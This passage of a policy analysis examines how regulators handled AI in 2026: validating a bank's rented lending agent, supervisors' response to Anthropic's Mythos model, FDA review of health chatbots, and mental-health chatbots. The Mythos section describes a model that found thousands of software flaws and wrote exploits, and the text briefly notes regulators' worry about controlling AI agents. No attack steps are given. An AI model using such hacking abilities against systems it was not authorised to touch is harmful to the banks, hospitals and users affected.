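The bank could use the lending agent described earlier for the same car loans. It would rent the underlying model from an outside developer over the internet, then add its own instructions, its lending policy and a connection to its records. No federal guidance calls for running the credit-scoring checks on the agent, but a careful bank might try.

A bank can easily add the agent to its inventory, but the entry must list everything that can change the agent's behaviour: the version of the developer's model, the bank's instructions, and the tools and records the agent can use. The developer may update the model at any time, so the bank needs a contract that fixes the version or at least requires the developer to give notice of updates.

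Stating a purpose is harder, because the general-purpose model underneath the agent doesn't have one. Even the agent's own purpose combines reading applications, asking for missing papers and recommending a decision, and success means something different for each task. Under the OCC's framework, a bank may also record what the agent is not for, which systems it can reach and when a person has to step in. These limits are useful even where testing is weak, because an agent without access to the payment system can't send money, whatever the model is capable of. They are also the main way the bank's checks affect frontier risk, since an agent with narrow access has less opportunity to hack other systems.

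The check of design and data mostly fails. Validators could examine all 60,000 loans behind the credit-scoring model, but they can't see what data a generative model was trained on, so they can't judge whether it represents the bank's customers. There is also no short list of variables to question. In 2011 the supervisors told banks to require evidence from vendors about a product's design and testing. The 2026 guidance accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, although the bank should still try to understand the product.

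The 2011 text suggested two substitutes for full access, and the bank can use both on the agent. The first is to vary the inputs. The bank could change only an applicant's name, or the order of her documents, and see whether the recommendation changes. It could also submit 500 applications ten times each, without changing them. If the recommendation changes at least once for 35 of them, the result depends partly on chance for 7% of applicants. The second substitute is benchmarking. The bank can compare the agent's recommendations with those of its existing credit-scoring model, and an officer can read the file when the two disagree. Neither method shows why the agent went wrong, so the bank can rewrite the agent's instructions and test again but cannot repair the model.

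Comparing predictions with outcomes works well for testing how the agent reads documents. The bank can take 1,000 payslips that staff have already checked and count how often the agent records the wrong income. Back-testing the agent's recommendations on the 10,000 loans from 2023 is less informative, because the method needs a period that the builders did not use. A developer that trained its model in 2026 probably included news from 2023 to 2025 about layoffs, interest rates and used-car prices. The agent could therefore do well partly because its training data showed how the economy turned out.

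New loans would give a fairer test, but their results take two years. If the developer replaces the model after nine months, those results will only show how good the old model was. The 2011 guidance recommended early-warning measures for outcomes this slow, but did not accept them as a replacement for the full test. Missed first payments would be one such measure.

Nothing that happens later can settle whether the agent handled a conversation with an applicant properly. The bank has to decide for itself what counts as a failure, for instance promising approval or asking a woman whether she plans to have children. Suppose staff grade 1,000 test conversations and find no failures. To see how high the true failure rate *p* could still be, they can look for the rate at which 1,000 clean conversations in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

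$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.003$$

At 200,000 conversations a year, a failure rate of 0.3% means 600 failures. This estimate assumes that real applicants behave like the test ones, and somebody trying to trick the agent would not. That is a good reason to keep checking after launch. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring under the OCC's framework may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance.

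The bank loses least in monitoring. It can keep every application, message and recommendation, and count how often officers overrule the agent. If they overrule 4% of recommendations in March and 11% in April, something has changed. The bank might trace the rise to an update by the developer and return to the old version if its contract allows. None of this requires seeing inside the model, but some applicants will have had worse service before the bank responds.

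A bank can still challenge the model independently, but only in part. It can choose validators who did not build the agent and whose pay doesn't depend on its launch, and they may know more about lending than anyone at the developer. But they need the developer's account of how the model works, and the 2011 guidance warned banks not to treat a developer as an objective or sole source. They also have less influence over the developer than they had over the bank's own credit-scoring team. They can reject the agent, limit it to drafting, or require an officer to sign every refusal, but they cannot order the developer to change the model. If banks depend on a few suppliers, threatening to go elsewhere may not help much.

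## Bank supervisors and the hacking abilities of frontier models

When a bank validates a credit-scoring model or a lending agent, it is checking AI that it chose to use. In April 2026, bank supervisors had to respond to a model that could endanger banks even if they didn't buy it. Over the following months, supervisors demanded a lot from banks, but only concerning the banks' own defences, while the developer decided who could use the model.

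### Who decided on the model's release

In internal tests, Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model could discover software flaws faster and in larger numbers than any existing tool or human team. The model identified thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had survived for 27 years, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School. It could also write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's security team compromised a web browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The flaw was in the browser, which the bank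 doesn't control.

Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which let selected companies use the model to find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. The members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, the only bank named in either account.

US officials were involved in the decision to hold the model back, but apparently did not order it. Anthropic had consulted the federal cybersecurity agency and privately briefed senior officials before the launch. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", which makes the decision sound more like a joint one. Shah describes it as Anthropic's own, and neither account mentions a law that would have let the government block the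 release. A less cautious developer could probably have launched the same model without asking anyone.

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to the Treasury. The chief executives of Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley came, but JPMorgan's could not. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. The Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders three days later.

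Shah complains that the Washington meeting produced no rules, no written record and no public statement. If hackers later broke into one of the five banks, shareholders could argue that its directors had ignored a warning from the country's two most senior financial officials, but there would be no document showing what the warning was or what it required. No court has decided whether such a warning obliges a board to act.

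Shah proposes that the agencies set out in advance when they will call such a meeting and who must attend, including major energy and healthcare organisations. The agencies would then send a written summary, which attendees would have to pass to their boards. Shah accepts that officials have some reason to avoid written records, because records can end up in court and limit what a supervisor may do later. The proposal would probably still make a warning more useful, especially to hospitals and power companies, whose chief executives were not at the earlier meeting. But it would place no duty on the developer.

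### What supervisors asked of banks

Much of the danger to a bank comes from how quickly AI models can help attackers exploit software flaws. If a bank takes 30 days to install a software maker's fix, and skilled attackers need 45 days to turn the flaw it repairs into a working exploit, the bank finishes with 15 days to spare. If a model cuts the attackers' work to two days, they have 28 days to break in before the bank installs the fix. The bank also has more fixes to install, because software makers use AI to find flaws too, and every hurried change to a payment system might break something.

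In a joint statement on 15 May 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the British Treasury judged that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human hacker, faster and at lower cost. They said firms should be able to fix flaws faster and in larger numbers, keep track of software from outside suppliers, limit how much an intruder could reach, and recover quickly. They also said boards should understand the risk well enough to direct investment, for instance towards replacing systems that their makers no longer support. They said they did not intend to introduce new expectations, so the statement relied on resilience rules that British firms already had to follow.

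The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks. On 7 July, Claudia Buch, chair of its supervisory board, sent their chief executives a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). She asked each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October, with resources, responsibilities and a timetable. The plans were to start with internet-facing systems, faster repair of flaws, better detection of intruders, and checks on whether suppliers could keep up. Longer-term work included replacing obsolete technology and dividing networks into segments so that a break-in at one point would not open everything else. Buch advised banks to assume that attackers would get through their outer defences, and told them to deal without delay with weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections and a 2024 cyber stress test.

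The letter also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). The ECB thus gave three of the five banks at the Washington briefing a written deadline for their European business. Pape suggests that American regulators may eventually make similar demands.

Buch based the request on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law on technology risk in finance. Her detailed measures were suggestions, so a bank could choose others. But the supervisors assigned to each bank will discuss its plan and monitor its progress, so a bank that submits a thin plan will have to explain it. The ECB will also compare the plans and share its conclusions. To make room for the work, the ECB postponed its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider, case by case, adjusting inspections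 and some repairs in less urgent areas. Some other technology problems may therefore go unexamined for longer.

The Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how British firms and the wider sector respond to an incident and restore services such as payments, and how the disruption could affect financial stability. The Bank is also updating CBEST, a scheme in which testers imitate real attackers, to reflect attackers' current abilities. It scheduled a separate exercise for December, in which the authorities would rehearse their response to several frontier AI incidents at once. Since July it has run a forum where financial firms with access to advanced models exchange information with regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre.

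Both the stress test and CBEST measure a bank's resilience to cyberattack. If CBEST testers used a frontier model to plan their attacks, they would also learn something about the model, but only what it could do to that bank.

### Powers over banks, suppliers and models

Banks can't remove this danger by themselves because other companies own much of the vulnerable software. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a warning on the same day as Buch's letter. The board called for a coordinated response from AI providers, software companies, security firms, maintainers of open-source software, financial institutions and public authorities. It also noted that the leading AI providers are concentrated outside the EU. The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets backed the warning, but their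 next step again focused on financial firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that they were working with national authorities to clarify what they expect of those firms under existing rules.

Three different powers matter here, and different organisations hold them.

| Power | Who used it in 2026 | What it can change |
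|---|---|---|
| Making banks harder to attack | The ECB and the British authorities; US officials informally | Repairs, monitoring and recovery plans at banks |
| Supervising suppliers to finance | EU and British authorities, over cloud companies and other technology suppliers | How reliably those suppliers serve financial firms |
| Restricting a model | Anthropic, after talks with US officials | Who can use the model, and for what |

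Financial authorities come closest to having some power over AI developers through their supervision of suppliers. In both the EU and Britain, authorities can designate a technology company as critical if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The European authorities designated 19 companies under DORA in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. According to Marc Andries, who helps direct oversight under DORA, some AI companies were themselves interested in joining.

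Britain designated its first critical third parties in July 2026. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Adding one would not require a change in the law, which sets no limit on the number of designations. HM Treasury (2024) has also said it can designate a supplier without a recommendation from the regulators, though it expects the list to stay short.

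Google complicates this a little, since it develops frontier models and its cloud business is on both lists. But the British regulators oversee only the resilience of the services that a designated company provides to financial firms, not the rest of its business.

Designation would impose obligations on an AI developer. The EU's lead overseer can request information, investigate, inspect and issue recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances. Thomas writes in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* that British regulators can require the supplier itself to undergo resilience testing, report incidents and provide information.

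Suppose the authorities designated a developer whose model 40 banks use. They could ask how those banks would manage if the model went offline for three days, and require the developer to test its recovery from such an outage. They could also combine reports of the same fault from different banks. They might even press the developer to give notice before changing the model, which would help a bank that uses an AI agent for lending.

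While the service to the 40 banks keeps running, the same developer's phone app might help a criminal break into a hospital. A resilience test would not have measured the model's ability to hack, which is separate from its reliability. An overseer could perhaps use its information powers to ask about that ability, arguing that it threatens banks too, but that would stretch a regime whose purpose is to keep financial services running.

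### How far finance relies on a few developers

The case for designating an AI developer depends on how much trouble its failure would cause. The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey of 196 British financial firms on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the main figures, which show that outside suppliers matter most where the stakes are highest.

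| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI systems that come from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| The same share among systems that firms call highly material | 35% | 53% |

In the 2026 survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. That figure covers computing providers, so it doesn't show how many firms depend on one developer's model. The earlier edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), counted model providers separately, and the top three made up 44% of those that firms named. Both figures weight all relationships equally, so a model that drafts emails counts as much as one that screens payments for fraud.

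Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey, found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first two figures add up to 133%, so at least 33% of respondents used both OpenAI's and Google's models. Those firms may find it easier to switch if one developer fails, but a firm that uses one model for customer service and another for writing code may not be able to swap them immediately. Using two developers also doesn't protect a firm against an outsider who attacks with either company's model.

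Few firms seem to know much about the AI they buy. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article based on a Financial Times report, gives figures from the British survey: only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. DIGIT reports that ongoing monitoring, tests for data leaks and periodic reviews were each used by only about half of the firms that answered the full questionnaire, although 94% had a firm-wide AI policy. Only 105 firms completed that questionnaire and they reported on themselves, so the percentages are rough, but firms have little reason to understate what they know.

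Supervisors are not obviously better placed. In the Cambridge survey, 24% of regulators used no foundation (general-purpose) model, and 46% used no cloud infrastructure. But 65% had internal workflows built on outside models, and 48% used OpenAI's. Using such models helps a supervisor ask a bank sensible questions about its chatbot, but does little to prepare the supervisor to find out whether a new model can break into an operating system. That takes specialist hackers, a safe place to run the attacks and access to the model. The ECB and the British authorities refer banks to cybersecurity agencies for technical guidance, which is sensible but leaves the financial supervisors dependent on what others find out.

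### Whether defending the target is enough

There is a good case that supervisors were right to work on banks' defences rather than on restricting Mythos. Buch describes the change as a long-term shift not tied to any single tool. If that is right, a bank needs much the same defences whichever model an attacker uses, and keeping one model off the market only delays the threat. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also notes the progress of open-weight models. Anyone can download these and run them on their own computers, so no authority can take them back after release. A supervisor who spent the year trying to restrict Mythos could have ended it with badly defended banks and a similar model free to download.

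Supervisors also know banks well enough to tell whether a payment system has a working backup, and they have staff who will notice if the bank never installs one. They would do a bad job of judging frontier models, and other bodies, such as the government testers at CAISI, already do that work by agreement with developers.

The weaknesses of the approach lie mostly outside the banks. A bank can install a fix quickly only if the software's maker has written one. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that in December authorities were still hearing calls to act on poor patching by big technology companies and to find "quick and dirty" answers. If banks become harder to break into, some criminals seeking money will probably turn to hospitals, schools or small businesses, which may use the same flawed software without a supervisor who asks for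 a plan. None of the 2026 measures shows this happening yet.

Strengthening banks' defences also does nothing about other frontier risks, such as AI models helping people make weapons. The Bank of England treats one of these risks, the difficulty of controlling AI agents, as a threat to financial stability and cites recent incidents. Its remedies are again meant to help the financial system withstand such incidents, and they leave developers to deal with the agents' behaviour.

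The supervisors addressed a risk from frontier models more directly than any rule about validating a bank's own models does. But they addressed it for only one kind of target, and their evidence about the model came largely from the company selling it. Shah notes that the factual basis for the April warning remains undocumented, so the banks could not check it.

How much time banks had to prepare also depended on the developer. The ECB's deadline fell 207 days after the Washington briefing, and banks only had to submit a plan by then, with many of the repairs to follow. If Anthropic had put Mythos on general sale in April, attackers could have used it throughout that period.

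## US medical device review and consumer health chatbots

Bank supervisors can ask a bank about any software it uses because they oversee the firm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, so it can demand evidence about software only if the software legally counts as a device, which depends mostly on its intended use.

### How software becomes a medical device

Under US law, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software can qualify without any hardware. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists programs for hospital administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying data. Congress also excluded tools that help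 clinicians make decisions, provided the tools meet four conditions.

The FDA has to infer how the maker intends a product to be used. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), the agency starts with labels and advertisements but may also consider the product's design, its distribution, and whether the maker knows that customers use it for something else.

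Starting from intended use makes medical sense because the same software can be helpful in one job and harmful in another. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer tests software that looks for lung tumours on 400 scans, 100 of which show a tumour. The software flags 92 of the 100 tumours and wrongly flags 30 of the 300 healthy scans, so about three in four of its warnings are right. That may be good enough for patients whose doctors already suspect cancer. A clinic then uses the software to screen 10,000 people who feel well, of whom 100 have a tumour. At the same error rates, it finds 92 of the tumours but also flags 990 healthy people, so only about one warning in twelve is right. The software's accuracy on the first group therefore can't establish whether it is safe for the second.

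The drawback is that diagnostic ability alone does not trigger FDA review. A general-purpose model might diagnose better than every reviewed product, and the FDA would still have little basis to act if the developer offered the model as a source of information.

### What a reviewed device has to show

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of devices in every class must generally register, list their products, run a quality system and report certain harms. What they must submit before selling a device depends on its regulatory route. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 AI devices in the FDA's database as of September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier.

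| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one | 1,553 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device | General or special controls can make this new type reasonably safe and effective | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 21 |

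About 96% of the devices came through the 510(k) route, and 1,230 of the 1,614 are for radiology.

UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, shows what the 510(k) route can involve. A doctor enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports readings by voice, text or connected meter, and the software calculates the next dose from the doctor's rule. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* compares UpDoc with d-Nav, an older insulin system with the same intended use. The maker supplied documents linking each software requirement to a function, test results, an analysis of how the software could hurt someone, and information on cybersecurity. It also ran studies to test whether patients and clinicians could carry out the critical tasks without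 making dangerous mistakes.

The FDA wrote "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies". The maker did not have to show for this clearance that patients' blood sugar improved. That is defensible for a calculator that follows a doctor's plan, but a patient might assume that "FDA-cleared" means more than it does. The legal category is also an awkward fit. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through review, notes that the app falls under a regulation for lung-function calculators.

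When AI devices go on sale with little evidence behind them, more faults remain to be found afterwards. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. A recall may only require a software correction, so these figures don't measure how many patients were harmed. There is a public record of device recalls, but no comparable one for wrong answers from consumer chatbots.

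If a device contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack, its maker must also plan how to find and fix security weaknesses after sale. This requirement covers attacks on the device but not the hacking abilities of a general-purpose model inside it.

### Updating a device under an agreed plan

The FDA built its device review system around products that change little after review, and a significant change normally requires another submission. Under a 2022 law, a maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

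UpDoc's plan covers six categories of updates, including new insulin products, more languages and new ways of entering data. For example, the maker could add a Spanish version once it had passed every automated test, clinical experts had reviewed it and, depending on the risk, users had tested it. The maker would then have to tell users what had changed. Every update must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Blood-sugar readings from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

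A bank that rents a model for its lending agent has to negotiate for advance notice of updates. A medical device manufacturer, by contrast, is responsible to the regulator for changes to its product, even when another company supplied the parts. If UpDoc's maker wanted to replace a language model that handled the conversation, none of the six categories would clearly cover the change.

Such plans are still fairly uncommon. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026, and only 12 of their records mentioned a plan.

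### Whether any authorised device uses a language model

A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Mesko also found no authorised generative AI devices in September. The FDA has given several generative products "breakthrough" designation, which gives the maker closer contact with reviewers but doesn't allow it to sell the product. These products include tools that read chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report.

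In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for a platform that it said used patient-facing large language models. The FDA's summary of UpDoc's December 2025 clearance describes a "Conversation Service" but never mentions a language model. Innolitics could not establish whether the announcement referred to that clearance or a newer one. If it was the same product, a language model most likely talks to the patient and turns her answers into data, while ordinary code calculates the dose. The main danger would then be a misheard blood-sugar reading, since the model could not choose a dose itself.

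The FDA has said that its list of AI devices isn't comprehensive and that it finds these devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries. It planned to explore ways of tagging products that contain language models, but for now a device could contain one without the public record showing it.

### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two guidances that mark the limits of what it regulates. One covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps someone make a medical decision, and the other covers "general wellness" products such as fitness trackers. The FDA reissued the clinical decision support guidance on 29 January.

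The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that keep a tool outside the device definition. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must also be able to check the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

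The conditions come from the 2016 law and did not change, but the FDA now applies them less strictly. Under the 2022 version, a tool that gave a doctor one answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. It treats some software that estimates a patient's risk of disease the same way. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the old and new texts and notes that developers can also describe their methods in less detail.

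The wellness guidance changed more. The FDA had earlier sent the wearables maker WHOOP a warning letter because it considered estimating blood pressure inherently tied to diagnosing disease. Under the new text, a wearable may estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without review if it is non-invasive, its maker intends it only for wellness, and it doesn't guide treatment. The device may suggest that a user see a professional but may not call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, and it is hard to see how a user could judge the urgency of such a message.

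Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. The guidance explained how to show that a program's output is medically meaningful, correctly calculated and valid for the intended patients. The withdrawal may matter less than it appears to, because the FDA's decision-support guidance three weeks later still listed a document with the same title among the policies the agency intended to follow, and linked to the version from an international forum of regulators.

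Lawyers disagreed about how significant the changes were. Gonzalez and Newberger saw a push towards deregulation and asked whether the FDA had put innovation ahead of patient safety. They also found it unusual that the agency made such changes without inviting public comment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), which covers only decision support, found helpful clarifications and no fundamental shift.

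Covington's reading is fairly accurate for clinical software, where the legal test has not changed and the FDA can withdraw its leniency later. The FDA did loosen its policy on wearables, since a company can now sell a feature much like one that had drawn a warning letter. Neither document helped chatbot makers much. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the changes as AI policy, but Covington notes that the decision-support guidance sets out no policy on AI or on consumer tools.

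### One answer about chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old man has felt tightness in his chest for three weeks when he climbs stairs, and it goes away when he rests. Three products run on the same general-purpose model. Each lists the most likely causes as angina, acid reflux and a strained muscle, in that order, and recommends an electrocardiogram this week. The first is an app sold to patients for assessing chest pain, the second is a tool for doctors, and the third is a consumer chatbot.

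| | Reviewed device | Tool for clinicians | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Assessing patients' chest pain | Helping doctors consider causes | General information |
| FDA review before sale | Yes | No, if it meets all four conditions | No |
| Evidence the maker must provide | Software tests, risk analysis, usability, and clinical data if the FDA requires it | Enough explanation for a doctor to check the answer | None under device law |
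| Changing the model | A new application if the change is significant, unless an agreed plan covers it | The maker decides, as long as the tool still meets the conditions | The developer decides |
| After a harmful answer | The maker reports serious harm to the FDA | The doctor answers for her decision | The user can complain or sue |

Now suppose the pain started 20 minutes ago and is spreading down his left arm. All three products tell the user to treat it as a possible heart attack. The chatbot's duties stay the same, but the doctor's tool may now be a device. The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because doctors have too little time to check the reasoning and people rely more on automated advice under time pressure. For example, the FDA won't enforce the device rules against a tool that estimates the risk of future heart problems from blood pressure,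 smoking and similar facts, but the same tool needs review if it predicts an event within 24 hours. A tool that read the heart trace itself would also be a device, however much time the doctor had.

As written, the rules should be stricter for consumer chatbots than for doctors' tools. The exemption for decision support covers only software for professionals, and the FDA states that software that supports or provides recommendations to patients is a device. An earlier FDA draft proposed leniency for some consumer tools, but Covington notes that the agency left this out of both the 2022 and 2026 versions. Consumer chatbots escape review because their developers say they aren't for diagnosis and the FDA has chosen not to challenge that claim.

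In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can use a person's own health records. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In a Petrie-Flom Center article, a student fellow and a Harvard law student argue that the FDA should challenge ChatGPT Health. They say OpenAI knows people ask about their symptoms, and that a design that doesn't stop them is itself evidence of intended use.

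The case for treating a chatbot as a medical device is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for an ordinary chatbot, because the product combines a user's test results with her symptoms and gives her something much closer to a personal assessment. But if failing to prevent a foreseeable use were enough to prove intention, a search engine could count as a medical device too. Makary made a similar argument in Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He said that if ChatGPT or Google is simply providing information, "we're not going to outrun that lion", and that the FDA would not shut a service down over one inaccurate result.

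### How well chatbots answer health questions

The benefit of not putting consumer health chatbots through device review depends on how good their advice is. The Petrie-Flom Center mentions chatbots giving misleading medical advice "nearly 50 percent of the time", but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing which questions and models were tested. Two studies from 2026 give more detail.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about a medical situation and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a family doctor. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the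 right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others missed the correct suggestion when the model gave it.

The participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe it more or less carefully than they did. Still, the gap suggests that testing a health chatbot only with complete, well-written questions may miss problems. The usability studies for UpDoc were meant to catch this kind of problem, but no one is required to run such studies for a chatbot.

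Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer product itself in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They presented 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 different sets of circumstances, and collected 960 answers. In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two, but it handled textbook emergencies such as stroke correctly. The researchers designed the cases as a stress test, so the error rate among ordinary users could be much lower.

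These results are probably partly out of date. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ all date from 2024, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since the test of ChatGPT Health, so neither error rate should be applied to the chatbots people use in December 2026. But better medical knowledge alone would not fix the problem in the British trial, because the models could already identify the likely condition in most cases. A newer chatbot would have to be better at getting users to report missing symptoms and at making its main advice hard to overlook. That is plausible, but showing it would take another trial with people, and scores on developers' own health benchmarks are weaker evidence.

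There is also evidence that conversational software can help patients when its job is narrow. Innolitics traces UpDoc to a Stanford randomised trial of a voice assistant that helped people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The trial had only 32 participants, but those with the assistant reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days with standard care. A general chatbot could also help people who can't afford a doctor or would wait weeks to see one. Their realistic alternative may be a web search or no advice at all, so a chatbot could leave some of them better off even if it made mistakes that no clinic would accept.

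### Plans for generative AI devices

On 18 August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses on the paper's web page that it is neither draft guidance nor a proposal to change policy. According to Covington's (2026) summary, a product is riskier the more strongly it directs the user towards an action and the worse the consequences of a wrong output.

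A generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, so the FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes this approach as partly inspired by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. A product might have to pass benchmark tests before sale and then work under monitoring. The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer checks afterwards, which would make safety depend heavily on monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards were still looser than they should be.

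Some companies are keeping their generative AI products outside FDA device review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, said most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig", she added. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, launched a generative feature in 2024 that gives users personalised wellness advice, and said the feature needed no FDA submission. These examples are some evidence that device rules influence what companies build, but they aren't clear evidence of regulatory arbitrage, because a tool that schedules appointments carries less medical risk than one that diagnoses.

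One idea in the paper is to let developers file confidential information about a general-purpose model with the FDA, which reviewers could consult whenever a manufacturer built a device on that model. Under a similar arrangement for drugs, a supplier of gel capsules can disclose its recipe to the FDA without revealing it to the drug company. The files could fill a gap in review, because a device maker can't supply information that the developer never gave it. But filing would be voluntary, and it wouldn't bring a developer's own chatbot under review.

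The comment period closed on 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies submitted hundreds of responses. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants greater oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. The FDA would have to give up intended use as the test for those products, which would probably require a new law from Congress.

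## Mental-health chatbots as a test of regulatory arbitrage

FDA device review depends on a product's intended use, so a company can avoid it by offering a chatbot for "wellness" or friendship instead of for treating depression. Users may still rely on the chatbot much as they would on a therapist. This looks like regulatory arbitrage, but proving it requires showing that similar services face different rules, that companies shift to the less regulated kind because of the difference, and that the risk does not fall when they do.

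The hardest part of proving regulatory arbitrage is usually showing why firms or users moved outside the regulated category. A firm that drops the word "therapy" to avoid review is responding to the rules, but users who leave a therapy app for ChatGPT because it is free and converses better might have left under any rules. Regulation would still be part of the reason they left if the cost of testing made the therapy app more expensive or delayed improvements to it.

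Avoiding a rule can also be harmless. A company that turns its therapy chatbot into a mood diary avoids review, but the diary can't give a suicidal person bad advice.

### Why Woebot closed

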